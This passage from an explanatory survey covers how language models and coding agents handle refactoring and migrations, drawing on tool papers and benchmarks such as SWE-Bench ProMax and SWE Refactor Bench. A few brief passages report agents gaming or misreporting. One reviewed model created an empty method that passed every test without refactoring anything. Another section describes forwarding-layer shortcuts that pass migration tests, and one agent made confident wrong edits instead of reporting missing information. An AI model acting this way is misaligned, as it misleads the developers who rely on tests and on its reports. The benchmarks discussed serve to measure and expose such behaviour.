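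MM-Assist has the editor list the classes to which a method could legally move, ranks them by how similar their code is to the method, and asks the model to choose from a short list rather than name any class. The table shows how often the top three suggestions included the move that developers had actually made. Small classes are those with fewer than 15 methods. An instance method runs on a particular object, while a static method belongs to the class as a whole.

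| Kind of method moved | GPT-4o alone | MM-Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Instance method, small class | 58% | 80% |
| Instance method, large class | 8% | 36% |
| Static method, small class | 4% | 18% |
| Static method, large class | 1% | 15% |

The difference between the instance and static rows reflects how much the preconditions narrow the choice of destination. An instance method can move only to the class of one of its parameters or of a field in its current class, so it has few legal destinations, and the model usually picks well among them. A static method can move to almost any class, so the checks rule out few of the 21,615 classes in the search engine Elasticsearch.

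### Renaming an idea across a project

A more recent hybrid addresses two limits of the Rename command. In Apache Flink, a system for processing streams of data, a developer decided to change the term "join hint" to "query hint", which meant renaming 24 fields, methods, classes and variables in 39 files. A standard Rename command handles only one of them at a time. It also can't detect that the developer wanted to keep the old name for public methods, which code outside the project may call.

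*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of the 249,000 renames in 100 Java projects came in groups like this. The 30 developers who answered its survey spent an average of 34 minutes on such a job, and all were interested in automating it.

Their tool, CoRenameAgent, starts when the developer renames one thing. A model writes a general rule, such as "rename Join to Query", and suggests other names in the file that fit. The developer accepts or rejects each one. After a rejection, the model adds a condition to the rule, such as leaving public methods alone. The tool then looks for related files and repeats the process there. The model never edits the code itself. It sends each accepted rename to the editor's engine, which blocks the change if the new name would cause a conflict. The researchers call this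 "safe by construction", which slightly overstates its safety given the engine bugs above, but the design does prevent careless edits by the model.

On the Flink example, CoRenameAgent found 19 of the 24 names. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 6 when running Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also tested Claude Code with access to the engine's rename tools on ten other groups of renames from Flink. It made 27 percent of the developers' renames, and only 21 percent of the renames it made matched theirs. Access to a reliable rename command made little difference to whether the agent picked the right names.

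On 157 groups of recent renames from seven projects, CoRenameAgent with OpenAI's o4-mini found 53 percent of the developers' renames, and 45 percent of its suggestions were right. Codex with the newer GPT-5.4-mini found 73 percent, but only 28 percent of its renames were right. The comparison somewhat favors CoRenameAgent, because a simulated developer who knew the correct renames accepted or rejected each of its suggestions, and Codex got no such feedback.

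An experiment on about half of these groups suggests that the written rule matters as well. When o4-mini searched the whole project without feedback, 11 percent of its suggestions were right. This rose to 20 percent with feedback on which suggestions were accepted or rejected, and to 47 percent when the rejections were used to refine the rule. In a separate trial, 20 developers used the tool on their work for a week, accepted 91 percent of its suggestions and reported saving about half an hour per session.

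### A model writes the codemod

When the same edit recurs hundreds of times, asking a model to make it each time is slow and expensive, and somebody has to review every result. The model can write a codemod instead. *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches at Meta, using the company's Llama 3.1 model and 16 small changes to Python code, such as merging nested `if` statements.

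To write a codemod, the model received three pairs of programs, before and after the change, and described the change in words. It revised the description up to ten times, then wrote a script that rewrites the syntax tree. If the script failed on any of ten examples, the model received that example or the error message, explained what had gone wrong and tried again, up to 50 times. When the model edited programs directly, it received ten examples of the change and then rewrote each new program.

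The scripts had a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for direct editing, where precision means how often the program came out exactly as expected. The scripts occasionally missed places they should have changed. They averaged 34 lines, so a reviewer could read one script instead of hundreds of edited programs. However, the test programs averaged only 11 lines. Llama 3.1 is also an old model, so the gap between the scripts and direct editing is probably smaller now.

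Allain and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on writing rules for Comby, ast-grep and GritQL. They gave each model one edit that a person had made, along with examples of the rule language, and had it write a rule to reproduce the edit. Most of the edits were bug fixes and library migrations, not refactorings. GPT-5.4's rules ran without an error 99 to 100 percent of the time in GritQL and 73 to 93 percent in ast-grep, depending on the dataset. Failures often came from formatting, such as an explanatory comment where the rule language doesn't allow one. A rule that runs can still make the wrong edit, so these percentages are an upper limit on the share of correct rules.

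A codemod is useful only if it matches more than the example it came from. GPT-5.4 tended to write long, literal patterns with few metavariables. On the three bug-fix datasets, half of its Comby rules matched no more than one place. Rules for switching between Python libraries matched a median of two to twelve places, depending on the rule language. The higher numbers make sense because those edits tend to repeat. An older method, which turns everything two pieces of code share into a metavariable, instead produced some patterns that were too general and could match almost anything.

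Programmers also write the same thing in different ways, and a pattern for one version misses the others. For example, a loop can add up a list by going through its items or their positions. *Unprecedented Code Change Automation* (2024) introduces PyCraft, which has a model write such variants of an example and then infers a rule for each. Programmers still need to try a codemod on a few varied files first, because a mistake in the rule repeats everywhere it matches.

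### When a model edits the code itself

Direct editing is the most flexible method and the hardest to trust. *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta, 2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o. The researchers gave it 100 small Python classes and a list of refactorings to apply where they fitted. Over ten runs, an average of 84.4 percent of the refactored classes passed all their tests, and 80 percent of the classes passed every time.

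One failure came from a hotel booking class. The original code refuses a guest who tries to check in to more rooms than they booked, completes the booking if they take all the rooms, and keeps the rest for later if they take fewer. The model moved these steps into well-named functions but merged the "more" and "fewer" cases. A guest with two rooms booked could then check in to three, leaving minus one rooms on the booking. A rule-based tool extracting the same lines would have kept all three cases, because it copies the existing statements instead of rewriting them as a model does.

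After refactoring, about 71 percent of the classes also scored lower on a tool that predicts how readable people will find code. The average score fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and such scores are poor predictors of how well developers understand code.

The Java benchmark SWE-Refactor is a better test of specified edits, because the prompt names the method and the refactoring to apply. Xu and colleagues searched project histories for refactorings, removed those mixed with other changes, and kept only code that compiled and was covered by at least one test. The benchmark has three atomic types (extracting, moving or inlining a method) and three compound types, which combine a move with an extraction, an inlining or a rename. The best of nine older models, DeepSeek-V3, completed 42 percent of the 1,099 tasks, and GPT-4o mini completed 40 percent.

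A coding agent did much better. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.1-Codex, completed 138 of 167 atomic refactorings (82.6 percent) and 13 of 33 compound ones (39.4 percent) in a sample of 200 tasks. With only 33 compound tasks, the true compound rate could plausibly be from about 25 to 56 percent, which is still well below the atomic rate. But 26 of the 33 were extract-and-move tasks, so the sample provides almost no evidence about the other two compound types.

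In most of its failures, Codex did only part of the compound refactoring or made a different change from the one in the prompt. A task counts as a success only if RefactoringMiner finds the requested refactoring, so an agent that extracts the right lines but leaves them in the old class fails even if the program works. The 39.4 percent success rate therefore measures how often Codex did exactly what the prompt asked, and the other 60 percent of its edits did not necessarily break the program.

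Grouping refactorings as atomic or compound also obscures differences among the atomic ones. GPT-4o mini completed 59 percent of extractions but only 22 percent of moves, close to its 23 percent on extract-and-move tasks. Its difficulty seems to have been moving code between classes rather than combining two steps. Difficulty with moves can't fully explain Codex's lower success rate on compound tasks. Even if all 29 of its atomic failures had been moves, it would have completed 61 percent of the moves in the sample, well above its compound rate.

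Feedback helped greatly on some tasks. When Xu and colleagues added a second agent to review GPT-4o mini's edits and send back criticism, the model completed 115 of 142 extract-and-move tasks, up from 33. Plain moves rose only from 92 to 109 of 410. With a reviewer, a weak model did better on this compound refactoring than Codex, which can't have completed more than half of its small sample. Codex might therefore have fixed many of its partial edits with feedback on which step was missing. Tests alone wouldn't have provided that feedback. In some of the remaining failures, the reviewed model had created an empty method, which passed every test without refactoring anything.

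GPT-5.1-Codex dates from late 2025, and newer agents probably score higher. Agents can also use compiler errors and failed tests to correct their own edits, as the system in *RefAgent* (2025) does.

### Choosing between them

None of these experiments ran an engine, a codemod and a model on the same tasks, so advice on when to use each has to come from how they work and where they fail.

If the editor's menu has the refactoring, its refactoring engine is usually the best choice. Extracting `apply_discount` takes a few seconds, costs nothing and can't lose the assignment to `total` unless the engine has a bug. A coding agent can also call the engine if its harness provides the command, which makes a model's suggestion less likely to result in broken code. The result needs more checking in languages such as C, where the old failure rate was several times higher than in Java.

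A codemod makes sense when the engine has no command for the edit and the edit recurs many times, as with the 900 logging calls. Ten calls would be quicker to edit by hand or with a model. The developer must also be able to describe the exceptions in terms of the code's syntax. A rule can skip calls with two arguments, for example, but not calls whose message might confuse a customer. A model can write the rule, and running it on a few files first will show whether it is too narrow or too broad. This is safer than the quick search-and-replace commands that Sonnet 4.5 used in *CodeTaste*, which broke tests.

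Direct editing by a model suits changes that differ from place to place or that require reading the code to decide whether a place qualifies. One example is moving a method together with the fields it uses, since a refactoring engine may not allow the method to be moved alone. The request should spell out each step, because Codex often left one out.

A developer can also split a job between a codemod and a model. Suppose 880 of the 900 logging calls have the usual form and the other 20 build their messages in odd ways. The codemod can change the 880 and the model can edit the 20, which leaves few enough of the model's edits for a person to read them all.

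## Carrying one change through many files

F Prime is NASA's software framework for spacecraft. Its C++ code relied on one large header, `FpConfig.hpp`, a file of shared definitions that other files include by name. The header mixed basic number types with platform settings, project constants and build options, so changing one setting meant recompiling nearly the whole framework. The developers created a new header as the main entry point and switched the rest of the code to it. They changed 244 files, adding 591 lines and deleting 514.

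That is fewer than three added lines per file, and many of the edits are alike. But the job is still difficult for an agent that edits the files itself, because it has to find every affected place, including drivers, operating-system code, build settings and the templates from which F Prime generates more C++ code. A search limited to files ending in `.cpp` or `.hpp` would miss a template called `cpp.tmpl`, and code later generated from it could keep using the old header.

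The agent also has to follow one plan over a long session, keeping track of which files it has changed and making the change consistently in each. Halfway through, some files may not compile because others haven't changed yet. The agent has to distinguish these temporary errors from its own mistakes.

Small error rates add up over so many files. If an agent handled each file correctly 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, the probability of getting all 244 right would be

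0.99^244 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. For a change in 12 files it would be 89 percent. Real mistakes aren't independent, because one search often turns up many similar files, so this is only an illustration. A codemod largely avoids the problem.

### Tasks chosen to be hard

The F Prime change touches more files than any of the other 169 tasks in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, a benchmark that Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented at COLM, a language-modelling conference. They began with 29,782 candidate commits made after January 2025 in popular GitHub projects. Each commit changed both tests and other code, and its message contained "refactor" but not "bug fix".

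The researchers discarded commits if they couldn't build a working environment or if the developers' own version failed its tests. They then removed tasks that involved a single file, few changed lines or a very simple pattern. The remaining 170 tasks cover Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Rust. The developers changed an average of 11.5 source files and 261.6 lines per task, though a few very large tasks raise these averages. Only 30 percent of tasks involve more than 10 files. By comparison, 86 percent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes, involve a single file.

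Experts also rewrote every task description to specify the intended change, and removed tests that only one implementation could pass or that checked something the description didn't mention. An agent had up to 300 steps and $10 per task, and succeeded if its code passed every test.

The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2 percent of the tasks. The researchers deliberately excluded easy cases, so this result doesn't mean that agents fail at most refactoring. Many of the tasks also aren't pure refactorings. A language model that labelled them found a new feature in 43.5 percent and a bug fix in 41.2 percent. In one task, the developers of the diagram tool PlantUML rebuilt a scheduling feature so that it could work in hours instead of whole days.

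The six models in the study date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the record has since risen to 58.2 percent. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report this score in *Software Engineering LLMs* for a coding model that a large technology company built for its own developers. The model scored 51.2 percent before the researchers trained it further on 4,572 successful refactoring runs by another model. Although renames in Python made up 96 percent of the tasks behind this training data, the model improved on a benchmark with seven languages. But the gain amounts to about 12 tasks and wasn't statistically significant.

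### Where agents stop

The main failure on SWE-Bench ProMax was unfinished work. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, changed about as many files as developers did in refactorings of up to about five files, but fewer in larger ones. About one in ten of the developers' changes touched more than 20 files, while about one in ten of the models' changes touched more than 10.

Agents often edited the core files correctly but stopped before they reached outlying calls, configuration files, documentation and test fixtures (the prepared data and objects that tests use). The files they missed no longer fitted the new code, and the tests failed. Changing fewer files isn't wrong in itself, since an agent may find a neater solution.

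Failed runs also took more steps than successful ones. Agents would read some files, make an edit, see a test fail, undo the edit and start again, without moving on to files they hadn't touched. Shi and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is keeping a coherent plan across many files rather than reasoning ability. Their data can't really separate these two explanations, because a harder task would lead to both more steps and more failures.

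*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, shows the same pattern. Software engineers wrote its 70 refactoring tasks, along with checklists for judging the results. A language model uses the checklist to decide whether the agent finished the restructuring and removed the old code. In one simple harness, every model passed the tests on 60 to 80 percent of tasks, but none passed both the tests and the checklist on more than 39 percent.

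One task, from the load-testing tool k6, was to replace a two-step procedure with a single method and delete the old `SetMain` method. Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place.

Scores generally fell as the refactorings grew, but rose slightly in the largest group, above 571 changed lines. Many tasks in that group were mass renames, which repeat the same edit. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Thirty related but different edits may be harder for an agent than 200 identical ones.

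Agents also leave work unfinished in related programming tasks. *Update from Hell* (2026) examines upgrades to external packages, where agents sometimes spotted the relevant change in a package but missed wrappers, fixtures or calls it affected. In *WideSWE* (2026), one request can cover several repositories. One agent edited both the Python and Ruby libraries of the monitoring service Sentry, but didn't update every place in them that needed the change.

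### The same model in different harnesses

Shi and colleagues ran each model in two harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal, while OpenHands has more elaborate tools for editing files and running commands. The table shows the share of tasks completed and the average cost per attempt.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Cost | OpenHands | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | $0.19 | 41.2% | $3.60 |
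| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | $2.32 | 38.8% | $4.77 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | $0.10 | 36.5% | $0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | $0.93 | 36.5% | $0.78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.5% | $0.37 | 32.9% | $0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | $0.60 | 19.4% | $1.49 |

GPT-5.2 rose from near the bottom in mini-SWE-agent to first place in OpenHands. Its average number of steps per task also rose, from 25 to 115, so part of its gain probably came from working longer. Extra steps can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, took 109 steps in one harness and 114 in the other, and its score still rose by more than 13 points. Gemini 3 Pro did worse in OpenHands, so a harness with more tools isn't better for every model.

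Raghavendra and colleagues also found that the harness had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 38.6 percent of their refactoring tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 48.6 percent in Claude Code. Two other models made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in Claude Code and Codex as in mini-SWE-agent, and they searched and ran code much more. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first on Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, with 54.8 percent in Claude Code. That score would be hard to compare with one from a minimal harness like mini-SWE-agent.

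Cost varied far more than success rates did. In OpenHands, GLM-5 cost $0.24 per attempt and Sonnet 4.6 cost $4.77. Dividing by the success rates gives about $0.66 and $12.30 per completed task. With 170 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to tell which model is better. The dollar figures cover only model fees. Both models failed more than 60 percent of the time, and the developer time spent finding and fixing those failures could easily cost more than the fees.

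### Forgetting edits and failing to find places

Earlier agents had trouble keeping track of what they had already done. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 refactoring tasks for nine Python projects, with an average of 4.3 files per task. GPT-4, running in the SWE-agent harness, completed 22 percent of the tasks from short instructions. A developer with a code editor and five minutes per task completed 87 percent. In these first tests, no agent completed a task that required changes in more than six files. When the researchers combined three tasks that the agent had solved separately into one longer request, it failed every time.

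SWE-agent kept only the last five tool results in view, so the model could lose track of its earlier edits. Researchers added a running record of every edit and showed it to the model before each step. The number of completed tasks rose by an average of 43.9 percent.

The harness caused another problem by rejecting edits that left errors in a file. Such errors can be unavoidable. Renaming a function, for example, breaks the program until every call uses the new name. Each rejection also added a long error message to the text the model had to process, which sometimes distracted it from the original task.

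Newer agents seem to forget less. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 16 rules and then up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent followed every rule to the end, even though the session was by then as long as a fairly long book.

Missing information caused many more failures. In another experiment, each of eight groups of files depended on a value stored elsewhere in the project. As the researchers removed two, four, six and then all eight values, the typical number of tests passed fell from 32 to 24, 16, 8 and 0. Some agents also failed to report that values were missing. With all eight removed, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, while GPT-5 in Codex made a confident but wrong edit every time. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that a long refactoring now depends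 more on finding the relevant code than on remembering it.

Finding every place that needs the change remains difficult. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Pengcheng Xu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list every call to five functions in Requests, a Python library for web requests. The model found only about two thirds of the calls, whether it used a plain text search or a language server, a program that works out which declaration each name refers to, much as a refactoring engine does. About a quarter of the model's answers were false matches when it used text search, and the language server eliminated these.

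Agents did better at renaming, probably because they could search for the old name after editing and see what they had missed. They had no similar way to tell whether a list of calls was incomplete. With text search, they completed every attempt at six renames that each spanned two to six files. With the best version of the language server, they completed 83 percent, because it doesn't report old names in comments. The study is small, so the exact percentages may differ elsewhere.

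### Retrieval, instructions and sub-agents

A harness can help an agent find code by building a search index of the project. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 100 RefactorBench tasks. The index divides the code into pieces and retrieves those whose wording or meaning is close to the agent's query. One version cuts the code into pieces of a set length, which can split a function. The other uses the syntax tree to keep functions and classes together. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3.6 Flash, an inexpensive model, completed.

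| Instructions | No index | Pieces of set length | Pieces from the syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to change, where and how | 73% | 57% | 86% |
| What to change and where | 64% | 44% | 74% |
| A vague request | 48% | 31% | 56% |

The agent did worse with the badly divided index than with no index, presumably because it relied on fragments that lacked their context. Clear instructions mattered more than the index, since an agent with full instructions and no index did much better than one with the good index and a vague request.

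The syntax-tree index also helped three other models, and the average gain across all four was 9.5 points. The index made each attempt more expensive, but the cost per completed task barely changed because fewer attempts failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, completing 89 percent of the tasks. The original study's GPT-4 agent had completed 27 percent with the same kind of detailed instructions. Ben Amor and colleagues ran each setup only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

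In another setup, the Qwen model could hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions. It completed 66 percent of the tasks this way, compared with 86 percent for the single agent with the good index. The single agent completed every task that the sub-agent setup did, plus 20 more. Delegation may not explain the whole gap, because on 19 tasks the main agent never used a sub-agent, and it completed only 9 of those.

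About half of the 112 failures the researchers examined from earlier trial runs were incomplete changes or broken references. In Ansible, an automation tool, an agent moved some functions to a new file and updated nine imports in the main code, but left old references in the tests. In the web framework Django, an agent added an optional setting to a function without searching the project for its callers, and missed two.

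### Working through a large change

These results favour making a large change in stages, although none of the studies tested the full procedure below. For F Prime, an agent could begin by listing every file that mentions the old header:

```bash
git grep -l "FpConfig"
```

This command searches every file the project tracks, including templates and build settings. The agent should save the list of matches to a file and mark each entry when it is done, so that progress doesn't depend on the model's memory. Some matches will need no change. A distinctive name such as `FpConfig` should produce few of these, but a function called `stream` could produce hundreds, and a language server would help to sort them. A developer can check the list before the agent edits anything.

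A codemod can then handle the ordinary include lines, leaving the agent with the templates, build settings and unusual cases. The agent should work in batches small enough to compile and test separately. In the meantime, the old header can include the new one so that files that haven't changed yet still compile.

An agent that compiles after each batch can also see what it has broken. In a trial on compound Java refactorings, Ben Amor and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini completed 15 of 75 tasks without compiler feedback and 28 of 33 with it. The two sets of tasks differed, so the true gain is uncertain, though probably large.

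Sub-agents are best used for parts that don't depend on one another. In three trials with 12 independent fixes, Mohammadi and colleagues found that Claude Code completed every fix with or without sub-agents, but took 116 seconds with them and 168 without. On a migration whose parts had to agree, Codex succeeded in all three trials as a single worker but in only two of six when it divided the work. These samples are tiny, but it still makes sense to settle the name and contents of F Prime's new header before one sub-agent starts on the drivers and another on the services.

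At the end, the agent should run the original search again and explain every remaining match. It should also remove the temporary link between the headers, along with unused imports and outdated comments. Tests won't catch most of these leftovers. A text search can also miss problems, such as a name that the program assembles while it runs, or code that relies on the old behaviour without mentioning the old name.

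## Moving a whole repository to another language, framework or build system

A migration replaces a technology that the software depends on. This goes further than the header replacement in F Prime, which left the code in C++. A team might rewrite a C library in Rust to avoid memory errors, or move a Java project to a new build system because nobody wants to maintain the old one.

A migration is finished when the old technology is gone from both the source code and the build, and the software behaves as it did before. An agent can meet one of these conditions without the other, for example by replacing a C library with a Rust one that returns wrong answers, or by leaving the C library unchanged.

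### Why untouched code passes every test

As with refactoring, tests can't show that a migration happened, because untouched code passes them too. Adding more tests doesn't help, because their expected results come from the original program. With a bug fix, by contrast, at least one test fails before the fix and passes afterwards.

An agent can therefore get full marks while translating almost none of the code. Asked to rewrite a C library in Rust, it could write a thin layer of Rust that forwards every call to the old C code. All the tests would pass, but the team would still have to maintain the C code. A similar shortcut exists when moving from PyTorch to JAX, two machine-learning frameworks, because a supposed JAX program can import PyTorch and use it for the calculations. *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by running each migrated program on a machine without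 PyTorch.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Einsia.AI and Tsinghua University, tests both conditions on a wider range of migrations. It is separate from SWE-Refactor, the Java benchmark.

### How the benchmark scores a migration

The 20 tasks come from real open-source projects. Seven change the programming language, seven the framework, three the platform the software runs on, and three the build system. The smallest project is an upload server with 803 lines of code, and the largest is the database SQLite, with about 358,000.

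An agent receives the working project, the tools for both the old and new technologies, and written requirements. It has 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, and no internet access. It can run the original program any number of times, but it never sees the tests.

Scoring starts with an audit of whether the migration happened. Each task has 5 to 10 audit questions. The questions for cmark, a C library that converts Markdown text into formats such as HTML, include whether the build still compiles any C and whether the Rust code is really the implementation. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. Failing any question reduces the whole score to zero.

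The researchers ran the original programs on many inputs and recorded the results, which gave them 130,118 fixed checks, with between 113 and 21,769 per project. The migrated program must reproduce every recorded result. To make sure the checks worked, the researchers ran each original project against its own recordings and required a score of 100 percent, so a project left untouched would also pass.

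Finally, six coding agents, called verifiers, spend an hour each looking for differences that the fixed checks missed. Five each search an assigned area, such as the addresses a web server responds to, and the sixth can look anywhere. To reject a migration, a verifier has to supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the result must stay the same when repeated three times.

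The score for one submission is

score = audit (0 or 1) × fixed checks (0 or 1) × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)

where s is the number of verifiers that found no difference. Suppose a submission passes the audit and every fixed check, but two of the six verifiers find a difference. Then s is 4, and the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.8, or 80 out of 100. If it had failed even one fixed check, it would have scored 0. The researchers count a migration as accepted only if it scores 100.

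### The results of 520 attempts

Hong and colleagues tested eight models at various effort settings, which made 26 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task once.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one fixed check | 150 |
| Failed the audit but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one fixed check | 252 |
| Passed both, but a verifier found a difference | 60 |
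| Passed everything | 28 |

According to the audit, 340 of the 520 attempts were real migrations. Of those, 88 passed every fixed check, and 28 of the 88 (5.4 percent of all attempts) also passed all six verifiers. Thirteen of the 20 tasks had no accepted solution from any model.

The 5.4 percent figure includes cheap models and low effort settings, so it understates what the best agents can do. Claude Opus 5, at its second-highest effort setting, had the top score of 47.0 and cost an average of $74.90 per task. It fully succeeded on 5 of the 20 tasks, so each accepted migration cost about $300. Those five successes account for 25 of its 47 points, and the other 22 came from six submissions in which at least one verifier found a difference.

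At its highest effort setting, the same model scored 31.0 at almost the same cost. One more success can raise a score by up to 5 points, and each configuration had only one attempt per task, so much of this gap could be luck. The next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 28.5 at $143.50 per task. The researchers didn't test Claude Fable 5, which had led Scale AI's refactoring leaderboard in June, so these results may not show the best that models could do even in August 2026.

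### Why languages were harder than build systems

The table shows the results for each type of migration. Each percentage after the audit column is out of the attempts that passed the previous step.

| What changed | Passed the audit | Passed every fixed check | Survived all verifiers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | 81% | 54% | 18% | 31.4 |
| Platform | 58% | 38% | 24% | 17.2 |
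| Framework | 73% | 19% | 56% | 12.0 |
| Language | 55% | 12% | 33% | 5.6 |

An agent that changes the build system can leave most of the program alone, so most of the program's behaviour stays the same. In a language migration, the agent has to rewrite the program and can introduce errors anywhere in it. Framework migrations are hard because the application's own code doesn't specify all of its behaviour. A web framework determines many details, such as what an error message looks like or how it interprets a number in a web address. The agent has to find these behaviours and reproduce them in a framework that handles them differently.

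The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Moving PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library, to a new build system averaged a score of 64.6, while moving libsodium, another cryptography library, averaged 4.2. Without PyCryptodome, the build-system average would fall from 31.4 to about 15. Nine of the 14 accepted framework migrations were of the 803-line upload server. Of the four accepted language migrations, three moved JavaScript to TypeScript, which is JavaScript with added type information, and one moved a Go library to Zig.

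None of the attempts to move C to Rust, JavaScript to Rust or Python to Go succeeded. This is decent evidence that rewriting a project in a very different language is hard for agents, but the benchmark has too few tasks to rank the other three types with much confidence.

### The last 1 percent of checks

Many failed attempts came close to passing. Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 58 percent passed at least 99 percent of the fixed checks and 36 percent passed at least 99.9 percent, but only 26 percent passed them all. Across the whole benchmark, 18 attempts failed exactly one check.

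Four models failed the same single check when they moved Conduit, a sample blogging site, from Vue to React, two frameworks for building web interfaces. They passed the other 21,768 checks. The original site uses hash routing, meaning the part of the address after a `#` determines what the page shows. When someone opens the original site at `/`, the address changes to `/#/`, but in the React versions it stayed at `/`.

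Hong and colleagues write that this breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site, which may be an overstatement. If all the old addresses had stopped working, more than one of the 21,769 checks would probably have failed, unless hardly any of them opened such an address. Perhaps the old links still worked and the new site only failed to add `#/` to the plain address. A developer could find out by opening a few old links.

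Five models failed one of the 381 checks for PyCryptodome. The package they built had an empty description, so its page on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python packages, would not explain what the library does. The library would still encrypt and decrypt data correctly.

Both faults look quick to fix once somebody knows about them. The agents could have found them by comparing the new version with the original, but they would have had to check the address bar or the package description, which are easy to overlook.

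### Agents as verifiers

The verifiers found problems that the people who wrote the fixed checks hadn't thought of. One appeared in ChartMuseum, a server that accepts uploaded software packages, after an agent moved it from one Go web framework to another. Each upload request has a header that describes its content. The original server read this header up to the first space or semicolon, but the new version read it up to the first semicolon. The new version therefore sent requests with an extra space before the semicolon to different code than the original did.

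Another difference appeared when an agent moved go-yaml, a library that reads configuration files, from Go to Zig. The original accepts a comma as the decimal separator in a time, so it reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a date and time. The Zig version treated it as ordinary text.

Verifiers found at least one such difference in 60 of the 88 submissions that had passed everything else. Finding one typically took a verifier about 17 minutes.

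The results depend a lot on which models do the checking. Two of the six verifiers ran Claude Opus 5, and they found differences in 56 and 53 percent of the submissions. The other four, which ran different models, found them in only 22 to 26 percent. Without the two Opus verifiers, the benchmark would have accepted 46 migrations instead of 28. An accepted migration may therefore still contain differences that a stronger verifier, or the same one with more time, would find.

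Opus 5 was also the top-scoring model. The Opus verifiers found differences less often in submissions by Opus models (41 percent of cases) than in other models' submissions (65 percent), probably because the Opus submissions were better, not because the verifiers were biased toward them. The other verifiers showed a similar drop, from 29 percent for other models' submissions to 17 percent for Opus submissions.

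In *CodeMeepo*, Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an agent to look for missing features. Their system took a 15,554-line Python program, which manages optical modules in network switches, and rewrote it in Rust. The new version eventually passed all 105 tests. A separate agent, which had no tool for editing files, compared the two versions part by part and found four missing behaviours that no test covered. For example, the new program didn't wait for the switch's ports to be configured before starting, and it lacked the original's command-line options. The system added all four to its list of remaining work.

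This kind of comparison can reveal a gap before anyone has thought of a test for it. But the agent gives only its reading of the code, which could be mistaken, while a verifier in SWE Refactor Bench has to prove what it reports with a test others can run.

### A Rust program that still works like C

One attempt to move cmark from C to Rust passed all 4,184 fixed checks and seven of the eight audit questions, but scored 0. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, left no C in the project but copied the original code almost statement by statement, including its manual memory management.

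Rust normally prevents many memory errors through ownership. Every piece of data has one owner, the compiler tracks which code may use it, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Code marked `unsafe` can bypass some of these protections, so copying C's memory management into unsafe Rust loses much of the benefit of the move.

*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026) shows the difference with a function that reads a name from a network packet. The table gives the part of each version that receives the packet.

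| Version | How the function receives the packet |
|---|---|
| Original C | `char *packet, int packetlen` |
| Literal Rust | `packet: *mut c_char, packetlen: c_int` |
| Redesigned Rust | `packet: &[u8]` |

The C and literal Rust versions receive a memory address and a separate length. Nothing forces the function to respect the length, so a mistake can make it read past the end of the packet. The redesigned version takes a slice, `&[u8]`, which keeps the data and its length together. Rust checks every access to the slice and stops the program if one is out of range. To make this change, someone has to work out that the address and length belong together, because nothing in the C code links them.

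Whether the cmark attempt deserved a zero depends on why a team wants the migration. Hong and colleagues define the first condition as met when the new technology builds the software and the old one is absent. The submission meets that definition, but the audit also expected a redesign. The result would be enough for a team that only wanted to stop using a C compiler, but a team that wanted memory safety would have gained very little, since the rule-based tool c2rust can already produce a literal Rust translation without a language model. As *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) notes, such tools keep the structure of the C program and rely heavily on unsafe code.

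A literal translation can still be a good first step. Sartakov used c2rust to convert iodine, a networking program with about 12,500 lines of C, to Rust, and then had an agent redesign it one function at a time. After each change, the program had to compile and carry real network traffic. The traffic test caught a fault that the compiler missed. When the agent changed three pieces of shared data at once, the program connected but then stopped transferring data because parts of it were waiting for each other. Making the changes one at a time exposed the cause.

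The job took 37 developer-hours over four days. It removed about 69 percent of the raw pointer arithmetic, and most of what remained was in code that has to interface with C. This was one project, and Sartakov didn't try a direct rewrite for comparison, so the result doesn't show that working in two steps is faster.

An audit also can't rely on counting how often `unsafe` appears. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) describes a translation tool that removed the `unsafe` label from a function that still read from an unchecked memory address. The risk was the same, but a developer calling the function would no longer see a warning.

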